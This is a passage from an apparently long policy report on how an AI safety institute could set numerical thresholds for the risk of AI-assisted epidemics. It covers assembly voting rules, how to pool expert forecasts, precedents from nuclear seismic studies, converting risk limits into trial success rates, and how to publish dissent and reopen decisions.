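An institute can test how much briefings sway an assembly by running two assemblies with briefings from different organisers. If one chooses a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and the other chooses 1 in a million, the briefing may have mattered more than the members' values. The institute should also record members' views before and after the briefing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a comparison for 89 people at a Harvard event about a book on AI and extinction. Soares co-wrote the book, so the event was also an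 example of a one-sided briefing.

Earlier public deliberations offer some experience to build on. Landemore mentions Meta's 2022 online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and later ones about generative AI, but these covered subjects such as harassment in virtual reality and chatbots' cultural sensitivity. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a global citizens' assembly, but its first subject was climate. In September 2026 the campaign Citizens' Track on AI was still designing community assemblies.

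A national institute can hold its own assembly within a year and should not wait for a global one. It can publish the materials and invite institutes in other countries to put the same questions to their citizens. If the answers are similar, they will be a good starting point for an international limit.

### Equal votes, extra weight or vetoes

People on an assembly will still disagree about how much risk is tolerable, so the institute has to decide how to count their answers.

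Equal votes are the natural default. If each member states the highest yearly risk they would tolerate, the median answer would win a majority against any stricter or looser level, as long as everyone prefers levels closer to their own. The average would be a bad choice because one person who answered 1 in 10 would outweigh hundreds who answered 1 in a million.

With equal votes, a majority can impose a large risk on a few people for a small benefit to itself. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people below it while those further away share the benefits. If 950 people would get slightly cheaper electricity and 50 would face a serious chance of drowning, the vote would be 950 to 50 in favor of the dam.

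Giving extra weight to exposed people would help, but somebody has to decide how exposed each person is. That is a factual estimate, often a disputed one, so whoever makes it would also control how much each vote counts. Exposure can also change quickly, since attackers who find hospitals well defended may turn to schools.

**A veto** gives the strongest protection. In 2013 two borough councils in Cumbria voted to keep looking for a place to store nuclear waste underground, but the county council voted against it. The government had promised not to proceed without agreement at both levels, so the search there ended. The councils in favour represented the people living nearest, so even with a local veto it was unclear who should hold it.

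Vetoes become unworkable when many groups hold them. If 20 groups each have an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept is only 12%. The most cautious group would in effect set the limit for everyone, including people who would suffer from the delay.

The nuclear limits offer a better solution. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to any member of the public, however many others would benefit. An institute could combine equal votes on the total risk with a similar ceiling on the risk to any one group. The assembly would also choose this ceiling, ideally before its members know which groups are most exposed to a particular model. A majority could not then remove the exposed communities' protection when it became inconvenient.

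### Who counts as affected

An AI-assisted epidemic could reach almost anyone, so nearly everyone has a claim to be heard, whereas the people most affected by a power station live nearby. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) faced a smaller version of this problem when it noted that some French reactors could in principle cause an accident that affected southern Britain. Its limits could not control those reactors. A national institute's limit likewise leaves its own citizens exposed to models built elsewhere, and it also protects people abroad who had no vote on it.

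An assembly of 100 people chosen at random from the whole world would contain about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese, 4 Americans and probably one British person or none. This shares votes fairly, but the assembly would probably include nobody who runs a hospital's computers or lives beside a virus laboratory. An institute should therefore seek local knowledge separately, by interviewing the relevant communities.

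Experts can help identify those communities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks, including who was most vulnerable to them. Their answers are a reasonable starting list, but the groups on it should be able to suggest others. The experts could easily miss people whose situation they have never encountered, as the scientists in Cumbria did.

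Future people can't take part. Nuclear regulators addressed this by aiming to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as those alive now, and by not discounting harm to their health merely because it comes later. An assembly could adopt the same principles for AI, or appoint a few members to argue for future people.

Affected people also include those who would lose from a threshold that is too strict. A patient may die waiting for a drug that a delayed model would have helped discover, and a country with few doctors may have more to gain from AI than a rich one. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can identify which patients a delayed model would have saved. Landemore expects views to differ by region, with more emphasis on precaution in the West and on development in Africa and India.

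An institute should give people who would be harmed by a delay seats and evidence on the same terms as people exposed to misuse. It should present both harms in the same units where it can. For example, it could tell the assembly that a six-month delay would lead to an estimated 200 deaths, with a range, and would reduce the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.5 percentage points, which means 500 fewer expected deaths. Members might still choose to release the model, or to delay it if the numbers were reversed, because they care about more than the expected total. But they would know how much harm each choice was likely to cause and who would suffer it.

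## How to combine the estimates and fix the threshold

Suppose an assembly decides to tolerate at most a 0.5% yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. An institute asks three groups how large that chance would be if a developer released its new model without further safeguards. The superforecasters answer 0.1%, the biosecurity specialists 0.3% and the virologists 1.5%. Whether the release would exceed the limit depends on how the institute combines these numbers.

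| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result | Over the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1 + 0.3 + 1.5) / 3 | 0.63% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.1 × 0.3 × 1.5 | 0.36% | No |
| Median | middle value | 0.3% | No |

### What each pooling rule assumes

The **arithmetic mean** is correct if one of the three groups is right and the institute has no idea which. Each estimate then has a one-in-three chance of being the true risk, so the overall chance of an epidemic is their average. High estimates affect the mean most. The virologists' estimate makes up 79% of the total here, and the mean would still be 0.5% if both other groups had answered zero.

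The **geometric mean** suits a panel whose members are all estimating the same number and are as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, because such errors cancel when the institute multiplies the estimates. But it is sensitive to very low answers. If the superforecasters had said 0.0001%, the geometric mean would have fallen tenfold, to 0.036%, while the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 0.60%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are.

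The **median** is barely affected by one extreme estimate, whether high or low. If the virologists had said 15%, the median would still be 0.3%, but the geometric mean would be 0.77% and the arithmetic mean 5.1%. However, the median is also barely affected by a minority that is right to be worried, and with three groups it is just the middle group's estimate.

For a limit on the chance of a catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is the best default. The groups disagree mostly about whose view of the world is right, and events won't settle that in time. The institute should publish the results under all three rules but choose the binding one before it sees any estimates, because afterwards everyone involved will know which decision each rule leads to.

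It must also decide whether to average groups or people. If the panel had 12 superforecasters, 6 biosecurity specialists and 2 virologists, and each person gave their group's answer, the average over all 20 people would be 0.3%, less than half the average over groups. Recruiting more superforecasters would then lower the estimate without adding much evidence, since people in the same group tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging within each group first, then across groups, avoids this.

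### When to push a pooled forecast towards 0 or 1

Some analysts move a pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremising. Suppose two forecasters both start from even odds on whether a model will pass a test. Each finds a separate piece of evidence that makes success three times as likely relative to failure, so each says 75%. Someone who had both pieces would put the odds at 9 to 1, or 90%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 75%. Squaring the pooled odds of 3 to 1 gives the correct odds of 9 to 1. If both forecasters had read the same evidence, 75% would already be correct.

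In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a formula of this type, which raises the average odds to a power. It beat several common pooling methods on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. With that many resolved questions, researchers can estimate how large the power should be.

Nobody can do that for catastrophes, and the formula can push forecasts in the wrong direction. It moves them away from 50%, a sensible starting point for a close election but not for a rare disaster. Suppose epidemics of this size have a 0.1% yearly chance on past evidence, and two experts each have separate evidence that triples the odds. Each therefore forecasts 0.3%, but their combined evidence implies about 0.9%. Squaring the odds would give 0.0009%, a thousand times too low.

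An institute should therefore extremise only forecasts of frequent, checkable events, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test, and only if doing so has improved its past forecasts. Even for these events, the case for extremising is weaker when panellists have shared their reasons before answering again, because they have less private evidence left to combine.

### How one expert moved an earthquake study

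In the 1980s, two large studies estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of them. The studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The median estimates were much closer.

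The National Research Council, which later reviewed the episode, pointed out that when estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest numbers dominate an arithmetic average. Many of Livermore's largest estimates came from one of its experts on attenuation (how quickly shaking weakens with distance), who had used ground-motion data from the western United States to build a model for the East. Critics questioned the method and how well the model fitted eastern recordings.

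The US Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) told the department's sites to use the medians from both studies and leave out the fifth expert. The department noted that this expert's answers could dominate the upper end of Livermore's results, particularly for sites on rock. One reviewer of a draft objected that including the expert raised the ground acceleration used for design by about 25–40%.

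That does not show that EPRI's lower figures were right, because EPRI had used only three attenuation models and the department thought it might have understated the uncertainty. A single expert's input also explained only part of the gap between the two sets of figures. An early comparison found that the teams had made different technical choices, for example about the smallest earthquake to count. Further work at Livermore traced the gap to how the teams had questioned their experts, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to small factors.

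The Department of Energy's rules based safety goals on mean estimates but, as the department acknowledged, gave no guidance on how to account for uncertainty when choosing the level of shaking to design for. An AI risk threshold should specify whether the limit applies to the mean, the median or a more cautious figure. Otherwise, two institutes could apply the same limit to the same estimates and reach opposite decisions.

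### Asking an integrator to represent the whole field

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to recommend a better method. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that such studies differed mainly because of their procedures, not their science. The committee also thought that earlier projects had spread responsibility for the final result too widely, given experts too little time to argue face to face, and often decided on equal weights before checking whether these made sense.

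The committee's most thorough procedure works as follows:

1. Supporters of rival models present and defend them before a panel.
2. Each panel member evaluates all the models and gives a personal estimate, with its uncertainty.
3. Each member then estimates what the whole field would conclude if everyone in it had studied the same evidence.
4. An integrator, usually a team of two or three people, combines the answers into one probability distribution and defends it to the panel and to outside reviewers.

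The integrator aims for a distribution that represents every view an informed specialist could defend, weighted by how much support each deserves. Panel members only have to agree that this distribution describes the field fairly, which the committee found much easier to achieve in its workshops than agreement on the science.

The integrator tries to create conditions that justify equal weights. Members should be equally credible and well informed, depend on each other's data and models to a similar degree, and together form an unbiased sample of the field. If one member's position is much rarer in the field than on the panel, the integrator can give that position less weight.

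In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout a large region of the United States. On a panel of five, this expert would have a fifth of the weight. If only one specialist in a hundred held that view, the integrator might reduce the expert's weight to a hundredth.

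Weighting can change the result a lot. Suppose four members of an AI panel put the yearly risk at 0.3% and the fifth puts it at 10%. With equal weights, the mean is 2.24%, far over the 0.5% limit. If the fifth member has one hundredth of the total weight, the mean is 0.40%, under the limit.

A safety institute should be wary of this power, because a rare opinion may be correct. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, giving less weight to the optimists about AI's mathematical ability because they were few would have made the forecast worse. The committee's definition of an outlier has a second condition, that the person can't support the view with data or reasoning that persuades the others. But a whole panel can be wrong to find an argument unpersuasive, so for AI the institute should also require the integrator to identify the specific error or missing evidence.

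#### Integrators compared with scored weights

Performance weights are a way to deal with outliers without anyone having to judge their reasoning. Under such weights, an earthquake expert who did badly on seed questions would have lost influence automatically, and anyone could have checked the calculation. But an institute has no suitable seed questions for catastrophes.

An integrator can use information that scores leave out, such as that a model relies on data from the wrong half of the country. But two integrators could hear the same panel and produce different distributions, and outsiders would struggle to tell good judgment from a preference for a particular result.

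An institute can use scores to weight judgments about near-term capabilities, and an integrator to weight judgments about the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The integrator should start from equal weights, give written reasons for any change, and publish the equal-weight result beside the final one so readers can see how much the integrator's judgment changed the answer.

The full procedure is expensive. Budnitz and colleagues mention sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more on one hazard analysis, and they define three simpler levels of study for other cases. An institute could use the full procedure only for thresholds where the pooling rules lead to different decisions.

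### Reading a threshold off the estimates

Testers can use a limit on epidemic risk only after someone converts it into a result that a model can reach. Parry and colleagues got the numbers for this conversion from the forecasters who also predicted the laboratory trial with novices. They asked the forecasters to suppose that researchers repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 for each of several possible results.

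| Novices who succeed with AI | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If the risk rises in a straight line between these points, a 0.5% limit falls halfway between the first two, and a 1% limit falls halfway between the last two:

5% + (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) × 20% = 15%

25% + (1.0 − 0.7) / (1.3 − 0.7) × 25% = 37.5%

The capability threshold would therefore be a success rate of 15% under the stricter limit and 37.5% under the looser one, so doubling the tolerable risk multiplies the threshold by 2.5.

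These thresholds are based on the medians in the table, and another pooling rule could change them. In the first survey, a quarter of the panel put the risk for 2028 at 1% or more without assuming any particular trial result. The arithmetic mean was therefore at least 0.33%, and a few high answers could have made it much larger. If the mean were twice the median at every point in the table, the risk would exceed the 0.5% limit even at 5% success, and the 1% limit would give a threshold of 15%.

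The estimates also include outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI. If an assembly set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for all human-caused outbreaks, the panel's lowest estimate would already be 30 times the limit. The assembly could instead limit the risk that AI adds. But between the first two points, each extra percentage point of success adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, so a limit of 0.01 points would allow success to rise by only half a percentage point. No trial of a practical size could detect that rise, so the institute would have to require safeguards without waiting for a measurable increase.

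The curve also doesn't measure how much risk one company would remove by holding back its own model. The forecasters were imagining a world in which a trial had produced a certain result, and in that world several companies would probably have similar models. To estimate the effect of one company's decision, the institute should ask the panel for two estimates, one assuming the company releases the model and one assuming it doesn't.

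Safeguards also change the curve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, safeguards cut the median specialist's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, so a developer could cross the capability threshold and stay under a 0.5% limit. But part of that reduction comes from a DNA screening law that the developer can't enact, so the institute should ask about each safeguard separately.

#### Wording the threshold

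In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should contain numbers so that people can tell when a model is getting close. The AI developer Magic has one of the few company thresholds that do. It covers models that make it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

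For the laboratory trial, an institute could write: "If at least 15% of novices complete the three core tasks within eight weeks, using the model with its safety filters off, the developer must add the listed safeguards before release." Running an eight-week trial for every new model would be slow, so a faster computer-based test could determine which models need one. The institute should set the score that triggers a trial low enough that the test rarely clears a model that would reach the 15% threshold in the laboratory.

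### How large a safety margin to add

The panel's estimates and the trial's measurement of success will both be somewhat wrong, so a threshold of 15% would not be exactly right.

If the true risk is a quarter higher than the panel thinks at every point on the curve, it reaches 0.5% at a success rate of 10%, not 15%. Such underestimates are quite likely, because risk models cover only some of the routes to harm. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that setting thresholds may require upper-bound estimates, although central or low ones may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

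The trial adds its own uncertainty. If a model's true success rate were exactly 15%, a trial with 77 people using AI, as in 2025, would have about a 4.5% chance of producing six or fewer successes. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 15%, the institute should therefore clear the model only if at most six of the 77 people (8%) succeed. A trial with 200 people would cost more but need a smaller margin, so the institute could allow 21 successes (10.5%).

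| Allowance for error | Most successes in 200 that would clear the model |
|---|---|
| None | 29 (14.5%) |
| Chance in the trial | 21 (10.5%) |
| Chance in the trial, and risk a quarter higher than estimated | 12 (6%) |

The figure in the last row is barely above the 5.2% of novices who succeeded with AI in 2025. A model with a true success rate of 6% would fail this test about four times in ten, even though the more pessimistic curve puts its risk under the limit. Adding a separate safety margin for each concern can therefore cause frequent false alarms without anyone having decided to accept them.

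Combining the uncertainties in one calculation is better. The institute can simulate thousands of cases, drawing the success rate from the trial's range and the risk at that rate from the panel's estimates, and count the cases in which the risk exceeds the limit. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the institute should act when the risk exceeds the limit in more than 10% of cases. The people who chose the limit should also choose this ratio.

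The institute also needs time to respond. After seeing the trial's results, the middle half of the forecasters expected between 8% and 15% of novices to succeed with AI in 2030. So a quarter of them thought that success could reach the 15% threshold by then, and forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress. If safeguards take a year to build, the developer should start building them when it forecasts that a model will cross the threshold within a year.

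### What the decision record should contain

The record should make clear who is responsible for each part of the decision. Under the seismic committee's procedure, experts are responsible for their own interpretations and the integrator is responsible for the combined result. An AI institute needs two more signatures: one on the risk limit, from the chair of the assembly or whoever else chose it, and one on the threshold, from the head of the institute. If the head chooses a different threshold from the calculated one, the record should explain why. The developer can publish a reply but should not sign or edit the decision.

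Outside reviewers should be involved from the start, so that they can get a badly worded question changed before the panel answers it. But they can become too attached to a project they helped shape. When the National Research Council reviewed the seismic committee's work, its reviewers met the committee three times and sent formal comments on a draft, but kept enough distance to judge the final report independently. Jackson and colleagues say that an organisation that provides services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer.

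#### Publishing dissent

The institute should publish every member's final estimate without names, and let anyone who disagrees with the result explain why in their own words. The integrator can reply to a dissent but not edit it. Dissenters should say what evidence would change their minds, so the institute knows what to look for.

Some reasons will be too dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how to get past a particular safeguard. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings open to everyone and sensitive details available only to trusted technical bodies. The institute can nearly always publish a dissenter's estimate and general argument. If it withholds the rest, it should say so and let a reviewer with security clearance confirm that safety was the reason.

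#### Events that reopen the decision

The Department of Energy's rules called for a review of each site's earthquake hazard about every ten years. *Ten Year Reviews of Natural Phenomena Hazard (NPH) Assessments* (McDuffie and Hossain, 2013) reports that, after the Fukushima accident, an NRC task force recommended that nuclear plants confirm their earthquake and flood hazards at the same interval. AI companies release new models every few months, which is much faster than faults change.

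Most participants in the AI workshop thought that important new evidence should trigger an update, regardless of the schedule. This works only if the institute has listed its assumptions and the evidence for each, so that it can tell when one no longer holds.

| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| A model scores higher than any the panel considered | Estimates of capability and uplift |
| A trial result falls outside most members' ranges | The risk curve |
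| An attack uses a route missing from the risk model | The list of dangers, then the estimates that depend on it |
| Testers or attackers defeat a safeguard | Estimates of how much that safeguard helps |
| An assembly changes the risk limit | The threshold calculation only |

For example, forecasters predicted what share of novices would succeed with AI if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. A result of 12% would be a clear reason to ask the panel for a new curve. But if the institute changes its risk limit, it doesn't need to ask the panel again, because it can read the new threshold off the existing curve.

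The institute should also review the threshold every year even if none of these events occurs, in case it has missed one. Until it finishes a review, the stricter of the old threshold and any provisional new one should apply, so that a developer gains nothing by delaying the review.

#### A checklist for outsiders

A journalist, legislator or rival institute can judge most of the process without access to secret evidence:

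1. Does the threshold name a test, a result and a required response?
2. Who chose the risk limit, and did they choose it before seeing estimates for a particular model?
3. Did the institute publish the exact questions it asked the panel, including what counts as success?
4. Did anyone with an exclusive tie to the developer vote?
5. How many different kinds of expert took part, and did they rely on different evidence?
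6. Did the institute choose its pooling rule in advance, and what would the other rules have given?
7. If some people's estimates counted for more, can an outsider see the scores or written reasons?
8. How far would the threshold move if the panel had underestimated the risk by half?
9. How likely is a dangerous model to pass the test by chance, and who decided that this was low enough?
10. Can readers find the dissenting estimates and the reasons for them?
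11. Which events would reopen the decision, and has one of them already happened?
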